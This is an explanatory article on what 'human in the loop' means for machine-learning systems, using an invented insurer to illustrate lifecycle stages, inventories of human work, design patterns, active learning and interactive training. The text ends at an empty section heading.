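# Human-in-the-loop learning systems: what the term means and which stages of the lifecycle it covers

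## What a human-in-the-loop learning system is

A human-in-the-loop learning system is a machine-learning system designed so that people's input shapes it. That input might be the answers the system learns from, or a decision on a case the software cannot settle. The phrase reached artificial intelligence by several routes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) names aviation, weapons policy and machine learning. Writers still apply the phrase to different people at different stages. Some mean everyone with a designed part in the system, from choosing the problem to shutting the system down. Others mean only the people who train it, or only the person who approves a single decision.

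An invented example illustrates the differences. An insurer's model processes 10,000 claims a day. It settles 9,000 automatically and sends the 1,000 with the lowest confidence scores to adjusters, the employees who assess claims. An adjuster confirms or corrects what the model proposes, and the insurer retrains the model on the corrections once a month.

### Models, labels and training

A model is software that turns an input into an output by a calculation whose details nobody wrote by hand. The insurer's model takes in a claim (the form, the policy and photographs of the damage) and proposes a settlement. The values of its many adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine which settlement it proposes for each claim.

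Training sets those numbers. The insurer uses supervised learning, in which a model learns patterns from examples that already have an answer and then makes predictions about new ones (Andersen and Maalej, 2023, *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*). An example's answer is called its label. For an old claim, the label might be "refuse" or the sum that an adjuster agreed to pay. The training program runs an example through the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the next output closer to the label. It repeats this many times across all the examples. Human judgement and human mistakes both enter the parameters through the labels. If the old files contain a run of wrong refusals, the model will learn to refuse similar claims.

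Inference is the use of a model after training. A new claim arrives without a label and the model calculates a proposal, but its parameters don't change, so it doesn't learn from the claims it processes. It could underpay the same kind of claim every day for a year without changing, unless somebody collected the right answers and trained it again.

The insurer also needs to identify the 1,000 claims with the most uncertain predictions. As Andersen and Maalej point out, a model's output does not generally show whether it is correct, so engineers have to add a way to estimate this, usually from the uncertainty of the prediction. The insurer uses that estimate to divide each day's claims between the software and the adjusters, and the estimate can be wrong.

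### The stages of the lifecycle

Training and use are parts of a system's lifecycle, but there is no agreed list of lifecycle stages. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI lifecycle from a data-driven perspective*, reviewed the literature from 2020 to 2024 and found twenty lifecycle models. These had between four and nineteen stages, with names that overlapped or meant different things. Official lists vary too. The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental body, lists seven phases, from planning and design to retirement. The FDA, the US medicines and devices regulator, also lists seven, but it ends with an evaluation of how the system performs in real use and does not include retirement. The Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* has three groups of stages: discover, operate and retire.

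For a system that learns from people, a list of ten works well, because it gives labelling and retraining places of their own.

The lifecycle begins with problem choice. The insurer decides that a model should propose settlements, rather than detect fraud or answer the telephone, and decides what a good settlement is. It then collects data by gathering past claims, choosing which years and kinds of policy to include. Labelling attaches an answer to each claim, either from the old file or from a fresh judgement. Training sets the model's parameters. In testing, engineers run the model on labelled claims held back from training and see how often its proposals match the labels.

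At release, the insurer starts using the model on real claims, along with the rule that sends a tenth of them to adjusters. Operation is the daily processing of 10,000 claims. Monitoring runs alongside operation because conditions keep changing and the old files may no longer reflect them. After a flood, for instance, the model may receive thousands of claims of a kind it has rarely processed. Retraining is the monthly update. At retirement, the insurer withdraws the model and has to decide what to do with the open claims and the records.

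The OECD describes its lifecycle phases as often iterative and not necessarily sequential. The insurer, for example, repeats labelling, training, testing and release every month while the system stays in operation.

### The learning loop and the decision process

"The loop" can refer to two different parts of this lifecycle, and the difference matters for understanding what the human does. The learning loop is the repeated cycle in which human input changes the model. The decision process is the series of steps that turns one input into one output or action while the system is in use. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) shows both in a single diagram, where data from the environment go to an algorithm that either trains a model or uses the model to produce a result.

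Suppose the model proposes 400 euros for a damaged roof, with low confidence, and an adjuster raises the sum to 650. The claimant receives 650, and the adjuster's part in the decision process ends that day. In the learning loop, the same correction joins the training data at the end of the month and slightly shifts the model's parameters, which affects later claims for damaged roofs.

No adjuster sees any of the 9,000 claims that the model settles, but the model has been retrained on adjusters' corrections from earlier months. The adjusters are therefore part of the learning loop, though they play no direct part in those settlements. The reverse can also happen. If the insurer stopped the monthly retraining but kept the reviews, adjusters would still decide 1,000 claims a day, but the model would never change, and they might have to correct the same error every day.

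Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that only the learning process should be called a loop, because human feedback returns to the machine and improves it, and the cycle repeats. A decision normally goes out to the person it concerns and does not come back. They add that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight. This is true for the insurer's 9,000, because a correction that enters the training data in March doesn't help a claimant whom the model underpaid that month.

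They also hold that systems which learn interactively from people are far from being deployed where the consequences are serious. This seems too strong, at least if it covers periodic retraining. Mitchell and colleagues describe AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Users authorise the agents' consequential actions, and the interactions can then be used for further training. Andersen and Maalej's catalogue of recurring designs includes both halves of the insurer's arrangement. In "Active Moderation", people decide the cases on which the model is unreliable (typically, whether to block a user of an online forum). In "Continuous Learning", developers regularly retrain the model on examples that arise in use. The same click by a person can be part of both loops, although the loops are distinct.

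### The lifecycle sense and the operational sense

In its broad, lifecycle sense, "human in the loop" covers human input designed into stages throughout the system's life. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) propose it as "an umbrella term to describe the roles and interactions of human actors" across the lifecycle of an automated decision system. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) write of "the systematic integration of human judgment into AI application development and operation". Andersen and Maalej describe people giving the system feedback "at each stage of the ML [machine learning] pipeline".

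These definitions agree on when people take part but differ on which people count. Züger and colleagues count only people who significantly affect the quality of decisions, and they accept that "significant" is open to argument. Suksakul and colleagues require that people have explicit roles, authority to decide, and set points at which to intervene. Andersen and Maalej are mainly interested in users and subject-matter experts rather than data scientists and engineers. So an engineer who decides which years of claims go into the insurer's training data is probably in the loop by the first definition, and by the second if the insurer has formally given the engineer that decision. The engineer would mostly fall outside Andersen and Maalej's catalogue.

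Some limit of this kind is necessary. A definition that included any human contribution would exclude nothing, because people choose the question, the data and the design of every automated system, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) stress in *Humans in the Loop*. Wilson and colleagues make the same objection to a common definition, calling it practically meaningless because it requires only that human input remain in the decision process "at some level".

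In the narrow, operational sense, a human-in-the-loop system is one in which a person takes part in individual decisions while the system is running. The legal scholars Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop as someone "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, place the human in the deployment cycle and explicitly exclude input in training or development. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, also consider only systems in operation and explicitly set aside the developer's design choices.

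A third group of writers uses the term only for human involvement in training, which Züger and colleagues find is its usual meaning in computer science. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes the typical arrangement, in which people label data or supply expert knowledge while the AI controls the decision process.

In the lifecycle sense, all 10,000 of the insurer's daily claims go through a human-in-the-loop system, because people labelled the system's data and their corrections continue to change how it works, but in the operational sense only 1,000 do. A brochure promising "human-in-the-loop claims handling" would therefore be accurate in the lifecycle sense but false for nine in ten claimants in the operational sense.

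The operational sense suits a claimant who wants to know whether a person looked at the file. Crootof and colleagues adopted it because lawmakers tend to think that way, but they call their own definition misleading because it draws attention to the one person involved in the decision and away from everyone who built the system. The lifecycle sense is a better starting point for someone who has to judge the insurer's system as a whole, provided that each claim of human involvement includes the stage at which it occurs.

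Within the operational sense, writers also distinguish people by their position. A person is in the loop of a decision when the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop when the process runs by default and the person can stop, change or override it. People are out of the loop when none of them can affect the running process in the period considered. As Baum and Laux argue, these positions depend on cause and effect, so a job title does not establish them. Usage still varies, and Crootof and colleagues describe some people as "in the loop" whom others would describe as "on the loop".

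If each of the 1,000 claims waits until an adjuster acts, the adjusters are in the loop for those claims. Nobody is in the loop for the other 9,000. Someone at the insurer is on the loop if they can halt a settlement before the money goes out, but the description so far doesn't specify whether anyone can, and most descriptions of real systems don't either.

### What to ask of a system described this way

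When someone says a system has a human in the loop, Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether the human is there for learning or for decision-making. If the human is there for decisions, they recommend also asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is of it. For example, an insurer that responds to a question about wrongly refused claims by pointing to its monthly retraining is describing the human's role in learning, when the question was about decisions.

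The person in a human-in-the-loop system can act at different stages. If an insurer says "our experts are in the loop", the experts could be adjusters who labelled old claims two years ago, a committee that approved the system's release, or someone reviewing claims this afternoon. All of them may matter, but only the last can act on a claim that arrives today.

An adjuster at the insurer can change one settlement now and, slightly, the model next month, but cannot reopen any of the 9,000 claims or decide how many go to review. Somebody else set that number at 1,000, probably to limit wage costs, and that person is not in the loop in the operational sense.

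## Listing the human work at each stage of the lifecycle

An inventory lists the human work in a system stage by stage. For each piece of work, it records who acts, what they supply, how often, what their input can change, and whether the designers planned for it. This helps identify people whom a description that mentions only "our experts" would probably omit, such as the person who set the number of reviewed claims at 1,000. That person affects more settlements than any adjuster.

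"Who" should be a job or a name rather than a department, and the organisation chart may show the wrong person or job. Suksakul and colleagues studied the diaries of two engineers who built a customer-support chatbot, and interviewed eight AI specialists. They found that people negotiated who had the authority to decide, based on expertise and the task at hand, and often went beyond their formal roles. This is a reason to ask the people who do the work as well as the manager who describes it.

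People may supply a label, a rule, a number, an approval or a veto. How often they supply it matters because the system keeps changing. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) describe how the lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and a law firm agreed in 2020 to investigate racial discrimination in Upstart's lending model. The search for a less discriminatory version took so long that Upstart updated its model before the investigators had finished. Because models change, an inventory of human work needs a date and a model version.

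Human input can change a single output or determine whether the system exists at all. Designers make room for it by providing a form, a queue, or a meeting where decisions are made. The engineers in Suksakul and colleagues' study based their first prototype on the company's manuals, and its answers often differed from how support staff solved problems. The staff had no way to add their knowledge to the software until the redesign gave them a web page where they could edit topics and log unresolved questions.

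### An inventory for the insurer

For the insurer, a completed inventory might look like this. Most of the job titles and details are further invention.

| Stage | Who acts | What they supply | How often | What it can change | A place designed for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Head of claims, data scientist | The target: the sum an adjuster agreed to pay | Once | All 10,000 daily claims | No, they settled it in a budget meeting |
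| Data collection | Data engineer | The years and policies to include | Once | Which kinds of claim the model handles well | No |
| Labelling | Senior adjuster | Instructions, and rulings on disputes | Once, with amendments | What counts as a right answer | Yes, a written guide |
| Labelling | Six adjusters | Fresh answers for unclear old claims | Daily for three months before release | The model's parameters | Yes, a labelling queue |
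| Training | Data scientist | The type of model and its settings | Monthly | The errors the model makes | Yes |
| Testing | Data scientist | The pass mark, and a reading of the failures | Monthly | Whether a version goes forward | Yes |
| Release | Operations director | Approval, and the confidence threshold | Approval monthly, threshold once | Which version runs, and which claims an adjuster sees | Approval yes, threshold no |
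| Operation | Adjusters | A confirmation or correction | 1,000 times a day | One settlement | Yes, the review queue |
| Monitoring | Complaints staff | Reports of wrong settlements | Weekly | One settlement, after payment | No, the reports never reach the data scientist |
| Retraining | Data engineer | The choice of corrections to include | Monthly | Later proposals | Yes |
| Retirement | Operations director | A decision to withdraw the model, and a plan for open claims | Once | All claims | No, nobody has set a trigger |

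The adjusters act far more often than anyone else, but each of their decisions settles only one claim, whereas the head of claims acted once, in a meeting, and affected every claim since. A brochure would naturally describe the operation row, because the human work is easiest to see there.

The most useful discovery is in the monitoring row. Complaints are the only regular source of human judgement on the 9,000 claims that the model settles. The staff who receive them can correct a payment but have no way to tell the data scientist that the model keeps making the same mistake. This gap would be easy to fix, but the insurer might never notice it without writing the row down.

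### Work that is easy to miss

Even people with technical training find it hard to trace a system's behaviour back to such decisions. Black and colleagues ran an exercise with 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on design choices and the harm they can cause, groups picked an application and tried to explain a harm in it. Many struggled to name a plausible cause or a matching remedy. They often proposed human oversight without explaining what would follow from leaving the final decision to a person.

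The earliest work is framing, which means turning a business aim into something a model can predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months that one of its two authors spent in the data science team of a large US company. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and its project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff first decided that a good lead was one that a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. It had scores for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges.

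Market analysis and business lore suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500. Many of the records fell around the cut-off, between 476 and 525, and the best models did slightly better than chance on them. The company decided against buying more data and halted the project two months later.

Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, with credit scores standing in for dealers' decisions and those decisions standing in for quality. People chose each proxy, and an inventory of human work that began with labelling would miss all of those choices. A business analyst later explained the failure by describing the difficulty of predicting low credit scores, although the project's original goal was to keep dealers happy.

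Choosing what to measure can matter more than anything that happens in training. Black and colleagues cite a health-care algorithm meant to find the sickest patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of past care as the prediction target, which added to racial disparities because cost tracked sickness differently in Black and white patients. They also cite work on tax audits, where predicting the amount of misreported tax selected quite different people from predicting whether the amount exceeded a limit.

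The insurer has a similar choice between training the model to predict the sum an adjuster agreed to pay and the sum the repair cost. A model trained on the agreed sums would repeat any past underpayment, and testing wouldn't reveal it, because the same adjusters labelled the test claims. Passi and Barocas point out that when training and test data contain the same mislabelling, nobody can tell from the test when the model is wrong.

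Somebody also has to write the labelling instructions, which should cover questions such as whether an adjuster who sees old damp beneath new storm damage should pay for all of it, some of it or none. Without a rule, each labeller will invent one. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that used people's preferences to train a language model to summarise text, in which agreement between the labellers and the researchers was low. In such a case, the model learns the labellers' idea of a good answer, which may differ from its developers'.

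Labellers will still disagree, and people must also choose how to settle disputes. If three adjusters label a claim for a stained ceiling, and two choose "pay" and one "refuse", a majority vote gives "pay". But Wang, Guo and Chen (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, regard majority voting as the naive method, since workers differ in skill, and describe alternatives that give some workers' labels more weight. If the adjuster who chose "refuse" is a specialist in water damage with a weight of three, and the others have a weight of one each, the same votes give "refuse" by three to two.

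The insurer's threshold is mostly a staffing decision because it determines how many claims go to review. If each review takes 12 minutes, reviewing 1,000 claims a day takes 200 hours of work, or 25 adjusters on eight-hour shifts. Sending 2,000 claims a day to review would take 50 adjusters.

Decisions on release and withdrawal include the decision not to build at all. Black and colleagues found very little published work on how organisations make that choice. They cite research in which time pressure, client demands and a lack of company support for ethical work led to systems going ahead without careful thought about whether they would do any good. Someone can also have the authority to withdraw a system but no practical way to do it. At 12 minutes a claim, the insurer would need 250 adjusters to process all 10,000 claims by hand. If it has kept only 25, its operations director cannot simply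 switch the model off, even if the inventory lists them as having that authority. A withdrawal plan would need an older version to fall back on or a way to hire people quickly.

### How the surveys divide the field

Two surveys organise the research on human-in-the-loop machine learning by stage. Both cover mainly the middle of the lifecycle, so they are of limited use for checking an inventory of the human work at other stages.

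Wu and colleagues searched for papers since 1990 and sorted them into three groups. The first covers data processing, which they divide into preparing data, annotating it, and labelling it in repeated rounds. In the second, people intervene in a model's training or outputs, mostly in language and image tasks. In one pedestrian-detection system, for example, people checked only the objects the software could not resolve, which cut the number of examples needing manual annotation by up to 67%. The third group covers complete applications, such as security systems, software-testing tools, simulators and search engines.

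Their survey gives a good picture of what researchers had tried by 2021. They acknowledge that most methods pass human knowledge to the model through annotation, which they call only the most basic way of doing it. They do not cover problem choice, release or retirement, because they describe the field's aim as training an accurate model at minimum cost, which assumes that someone has already decided which problem to solve.

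Wang and colleagues define the term more broadly, to cover "the whole cycle" from collecting data to acting on the model's results. Their review has three phases: preparing data; constructing features and training the model; and assessing and explaining it. Features are the properties of an example that a model uses, and people can be good at suggesting them. In one project they describe, players of an online game uncovered small circles of a photograph to identify the details that distinguish one species of woodpecker from another. Adjusters could similarly point out which part of a photograph shows that a leak is old.

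For each phase, the review records the problem, how people help and who they are. Of the surveys, it comes closest to an inventory, but it doesn't record how often people act or what their input can change. It also omits problem choice, release, daily operation and retirement, even though the definition covers them. The review does include the online workers who label data for small payments, a group that inventories tend to leave out. It warns that those who commission the work often overlook these workers, which can lead to unfair pay and let the workers' biases pass into the model.

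An even narrower classification, in *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (Dellermann, Calma and colleagues, 2021), has people enter the process at three points: feature engineering, tuning the model's settings, and training. By contrast, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance, with people as definers of requirements, trainers, evaluators, operators and final authorities. This broader list can help identify missing rows, but it is a proposal for how to design systems, so it doesn't show which of these roles people fill in a particular system.

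The gaps in the surveys probably reflect what researchers study more than what matters. Black and colleagues found the same pattern in about 1,000 papers on fairness, of which roughly 300 dealt with a specific part of the development process. Most effort had gone into statistical modelling, and much less into deciding whether to build, formulating the problem, and deploying and monitoring the system. They guess that these neglected stages offer fewer chances for new quantitative results. The surveys can therefore help fill in the middle rows of an inventory, but an inventory that copied their stages would leave out the budget meeting where the insurer chose its target.

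### Ten designs for human input

Andersen and Maalej take a software engineering perspective and catalogue ten design patterns that developers can reuse. Four are for training, four are for deployment, and two support cooperation between people and models at either stage. The last column of the table below gives a difficulty with each pattern, mostly from their discussion.

| Group | Pattern | What the person does | Difficulty |
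|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Active Learning | Labels examples that the model selects | Tedious in large amounts |
| Training | Visual Interactive Learning | Explores a visual map of the data and chooses what to label | The map becomes cluttered |
| Training | Trick the Model | Invents inputs that make the model fail, then supplies better examples | Retraining can have side effects |
| Training | Prompt-based Learning | Describes the task in words to a large existing model | The output can be misleading |
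| Deployment | Recommendation System | Decides every case, with a suggestion from the model | Does not scale, and people may trust false evidence |
| Deployment | Active Moderation | Decides only the cases on which the model is uncertain | Misses some of the model's errors |
| Deployment | Thumbs Up or Down | Confirms or corrects outputs while using the system | Distracts people from their own work |
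| Deployment | Continuous Learning | Keeps labelling new examples for regular retraining | Retraining can be expensive |
| Cooperation | Instance-based Explanation | Reads the reasons for one output, or how uncertain it is | Can make a wrong output convincing |
| Cooperation | Crowd Agreement | Labels the same example as others do, and a rule settles conflicts | Each example needs several labels |

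Andersen and Maalej expect developers to combine the patterns. Besides Active Moderation and Continuous Learning, the insurer used Crowd Agreement on the old claims. It still has no way to find errors that the model makes with high confidence, because those claims never enter the review queue. Using Trick the Model, an adjuster could look for these errors by altering an old claim, perhaps by cropping a photograph or rewording the description, and checking whether the model confidently proposes something absurd.

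The patterns also show that a small design change can greatly alter the human work. Under Recommendation System, adjusters would decide all 10,000 claims, and the insurer would need its 250 people. Under Active Moderation, it would need only 25, but nobody would look at the rest of the claims.

Andersen and Maalej drew the catalogue from the first 100 results of a literature search and from their own projects, and they say it is probably incomplete. It has no pattern for choosing the problem or retiring the system. Suksakul and colleagues add that catalogues like this one generally don't specify who has authority at each stage, who settles conflicts between departments, or how to record an intervention. For example, a developer could implement Active Moderation correctly without knowing who is allowed to change the threshold. An inventory can therefore take the tasks and their frequency from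 the patterns, but the organisation has to decide who is responsible for them.

### Does the broad sense exclude anything?

A list that runs from a budget meeting to retirement brings back the objection that a term covering any human contribution excludes nothing.

Some writers use the phrase broadly. Dellermann and colleagues define human-in-the-loop learning as approaches "that use the human in some part of the pipeline". In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) includes, as a simple case, workers who label training data. He even places the programmers of a self-driving car in a loop, though one that takes years to complete. Baum and Laux complain that computer scientists apply the same phrase to an annotator who answers repeated queries from a learning system and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

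Three limits could answer the objection: designers must have planned for the human input, the input must recur, and it must be able to change the result. A few cases show how much each limit excludes.

| System | Designed in | Recurs | Can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained once on old claim files | No | No | Yes |
| A model trained once on labels that the insurer commissioned | Yes | No | Yes |
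| A spam filter that learns from users' reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, in sufficient numbers |
| The insurer's system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the first case, adjusters recorded their decisions in the files years ago to pay claims, when nobody was planning a model. Their input was never part of a design and it has stopped, but it did affect the result, since different labels would have produced a different model. The third limit alone would therefore admit nearly everything and fail to answer the objection. It still excludes steps that have no effect, such as a correction button whose clicks the software discards. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026) makes the general point that putting a person in the process does not make their participation effective.

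The second case is a problem for anyone who relies on design alone. Suppose the insurer pays adjusters to label the same files again, and they happen to give the same answers. The two models could then have identical parameters, and neither would learn anything more. It seems odd that only one would count as having a human in the loop.

The spam filter differs from both of these models because people keep giving it input. Rahwan writes that someone who marks an email as spam is one of many humans in the loop of a learning system, and the filter passes all three tests. Its designers provided the button, reports arrive continually, and together they change how the filter sorts later mail. One report may change very little, and many users probably don't know that they are teaching anything. They still count as humans in the loop, because the tests concern what the input does and not what the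 person knows. Rahwan also calls the filter an active learning system, but that term usually means that the model chooses which examples people label, and here the users choose which messages to report. In Andersen and Maalej's terms, the filter combines Thumbs Up or Down with Continuous Learning.

The insurer's system also passes the recurrence test, because corrections arrive every day and retraining uses them every month. But the test causes trouble if it applies to each person separately. The decision to retire a system happens once, even when the designers have specified who makes it and what should trigger it. Excluding that decision because it doesn't recur would limit the lifecycle sense of the term to the middle stages, a flaw the surveys share.

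The better rule applies the recurrence requirement to the system as a whole. After release, the system must keep receiving designed human input that can change the model or its outputs. If it does, any other designed input that can change the result also counts, even if it comes only once. The inventory is still wider than the term, because it also lists human work that nobody designed a place for. For example, the insurer's complaints staff are in the inventory but not in the loop. A form that sent their reports to the data scientist would put them in the loop.

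This rule excludes a model whose makers commissioned excellent labels, tested it thoroughly and then released it without further human input, although many computer scientists would call that human-in-the-loop learning. "Trained on human labels" describes such a model more exactly. The rule also sets no minimum frequency, so a system that its owner retrains on corrections every five years would qualify. Anyone who uses the term in the lifecycle sense should therefore state the interval, which is a month for the insurer's learning loop.

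## Choosing how people teach the model during training

Before release, six adjusters spent three months labelling old claims for the insurer. Either they or the software had to pick which claims to label. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning: a state of the art* sorts the main methods of teaching a model by who controls the learning process (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023). The system controls it in active learning, and subject experts control it in machine teaching. Interactive machine learning lies between the two, and users and software influence each other in short cycles.

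A single system can mix these methods. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a mathematical review of learning from corrections, therefore finds it more informative to record who makes each choice than to give a whole application one label. An insurance adjuster might spend the morning labelling claims that the software picked and the afternoon searching the files for examples of a new type of fraud. Neither activity determines who controls the decision on a live claim.

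### Active learning

Active learning is for when examples are plentiful but labelling them takes a long time. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that labelling the words in one minute of speech takes about ten minutes, and labelling its individual sounds takes nearly seven hours. Suppose the insurer has 200,000 old claims and wants a second, smaller model that estimates the probability of fraud. At 12 minutes a claim, labelling them all would take 40,000 hours.

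The most common version draws on a fixed pool of unlabelled examples:

1. Adjusters label a small starting set, say 20 claims. The other files form the pool.
2. The training program fits a model to the labelled claims.
3. The model calculates a fraud probability for every claim in the pool, and a formula turns each probability into an uncertainty score.
4. The software sends the claim with the highest score, or a batch of high-scoring ones, to an adjuster for a label.
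5. The newly labelled claims join the labelled set, and the cycle returns to step 2. It ends when the adjusters' time runs out or when accuracy on a separate set of labelled claims stops improving.

A common uncertainty score is entropy, which UBC's *Active Learning*, a set of teaching slides, lists among several. For a claim that is either fraudulent, with probability p, or honest, the formula is:

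H = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

The result is in bits. It is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. For three claims in the pool:

| Fraud probability | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 | 0.29 bits |
| 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.515 + 0.30 × 1.737 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.52 | 0.52 × 0.943 + 0.48 × 1.059 | 1.00 bits |

The software sends the third claim to an adjuster. A label for the first claim would probably confirm the model's prediction. The model would learn a lot if the first claim turned out to be honest, but it assigns that only a 5% probability.

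With two possible labels, the other usual scores rank claims in the same order, but with three they can disagree. Suppose the model gives claim A probabilities of 0.50 for "pay", 0.49 for "pay part" and 0.01 for "refuse", and gives claim B 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Entropy selects B (1.57 bits against 1.07), while the smallest-margin rule, which uses only the gap between the two most likely labels, selects A. Someone at the insurer has to choose the rule, and the inventory of human work should include that choice.

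In an early experiment that Settles reports, a model learned to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time if people had labeled the messages it was least certain how to classify, and 73% of the time if they had labeled messages chosen at random.

A more recent test found smaller gains. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling on three public datasets, repeating each comparison 100 times. Each run started with 20 correct labels and went up to 120. Averaged over the whole run, uncertainty sampling led by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on the two classes. On the breast cancer data, the lead peaked at about 2.5 points with 35 labels and had shrunk to 0.3 by 400. An insurer that can afford only a few dozen labels therefore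 has more to gain from active learning than one that can afford hundreds.

A method can raise balanced accuracy and still detect fewer real cases when false alarms must be kept low. One of Uy's datasets comes from a telescope that has to separate gamma rays from background noise, where false alarms are especially harmful. Uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy on this dataset by 1.1 points, but it lowered the share of gamma rays detected by 3.2 points when false alarms were capped at 1%, and by 9.2 points when they were capped at 10%. Fraud teams have a similar problem, because every false alarm means accusing an honest customer. They should compare methods at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate.

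Claims the model is uncertain about are often also the hardest for adjusters, so active learning may collect more wrong labels. Uy simulated this by making errors more likely on difficult examples. These errors reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling more than randomly placed errors did on the breast cancer data, but not on the other two datasets. On average, uncertainty sampling never did worse than random sampling, even with 30% of labels expected to be wrong. This is reassuring, but the errors were simulated on three simple datasets, and they are quite different from the mistakes a tired adjuster makes when working from a blurred photograph.

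Choosing examples to label by the model's uncertainty can work no better than choosing them at random, or can work worse. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) lists three conditions in which this happens: a cold start, large batches and a shift in the data. In a cold start, the model has so few labels that its uncertainty scores are unreliable. A large batch can contain near-duplicates, such as 200 insurance claims from the same hailstorm, when a few would have been enough.

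*When Active Learning Fails* (2025) tested how active learning handles a shift in the data, using models that predict a chemical property of materials. The researchers left compounds containing fluorine out of the training data, then used the models' uncertainty scores to choose which of those compounds to add. None of the scores they tried beat random choice. Multiplying every score by a constant to correct it did not help, because this leaves their order unchanged. The insurer would face the same problem after its first flood, when new claims differ from those in its training data.

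Uncertainty sampling also fails when the model is confidently wrong. If a ring of fraudsters files claims that look ordinary, the model may give each one a fraud probability of 0.03. Each claim's entropy is then only 0.19 bits, so the system never sends it to an adjuster. For this reason, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, expect uncertainty sampling to be of little use for finding rare clusters of positive examples.

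The insurer can avoid most of these problems by continuing to choose some claims at random. It could train one model on 100 claims selected by uncertainty and another on 100 random ones, then test both on a further random set. It should repeat the random draw several times, because *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* cites studies whose results for random sampling differed by up to 13% on the same data and settings. If the two models do equally well, the selection software isn't improving the results.

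At 12 minutes a claim, 120 labels take 24 hours of an adjuster's time, but time is only part of the burden. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a study in which people taught a robot by example. The robot learned faster when it chose the examples, but people found its constant questions annoying. Some reported that they had stopped thinking or lost track of what they were teaching. A bored adjuster may likewise click "honest" without reading the file. A drop in the time spent per claim, or in agreement when the same claim is labeled twice, would be an early warning.

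### Interactive machine learning

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) introduced the term "interactive machine learning" to research on human-computer interaction. It proposed letting users train a classifier, view its output and correct it. Their tool, Crayons, separated an object in a picture from its background. For example, a user painted a few strokes on a hand and a few on the wall behind it. The software immediately coloured the whole picture to show its prediction, and the user painted again where the prediction was wrong. Most users said they had concentrated on the parts the software got wrong.

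In Crayons, the user decides where to paint, but the model's last output strongly influences that decision. Amershi and colleagues describe the updates in such a system as rapid, focused and incremental, meaning that the model changes immediately, in one respect, and by a small amount. An adjuster with no knowledge of machine learning could use the same method to teach a model to outline old damp in photographs of ceilings.

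The main attraction of this approach is speed. Amershi and colleagues describe biochemists who wanted to group proteins by structure. Machine-learning specialists produced a grouping, met the biochemists to hear their objections, adjusted the software and called another meeting. The specialists eventually developed algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

Users can also learn from quick feedback. Musicians used a system called the Wekinator to train software to turn gestures into sounds. A professional cellist who used it discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. Some students changed their goals to suit what the software could learn, which is harmless in music but would be less so at the insurer. If an adjuster stopped marking faint stains because the model kept missing them, what counts as damp would depend on what the model could detect.

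The corrections do not have to be perfect. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* mentions research on coactive learning, in which a person's feedback can improve an output without making it the best possible one. An adjuster could move a badly drawn outline roughly into place and go on to the next photograph.

The drawback of interactive training is that a person has to be present and attentive throughout. With active learning, a team can send out a batch of 50 claims on Monday and collect the labels on Friday, but an interactive session stops when the user leaves.

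Early sessions can also be erratic. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues let users correct a classifier by giving it keywords while it still had little data. The feedback improved accuracy, but the classifier's behaviour often swung widely at first. The insurer could watch for this by setting aside 50 labelled photographs that the adjuster never touches and measuring accuracy on them after each correction. If accuracy keeps swinging, or improves only on the photograph being painted, the teaching isn't working.

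Users also make mistakes. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson point out that interactive systems often assume feedback is correct, an assumption that matters most when the user's mental workload is high. Feedback can also be systematically biased. Amershi and colleagues report that people who train software agents with rewards tend to give more praise than punishment. If a user gives a simulated frog one point for every sensible-looking hop and the exercise ends when it reaches the water, a frog that wanders for twenty hops earns more points than one that arrives in five. In experiments, this bias led many agents to avoid the goal. The users had behaved reasonably, but the learning algorithm did not suit the way people give praise.

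### Machine teaching

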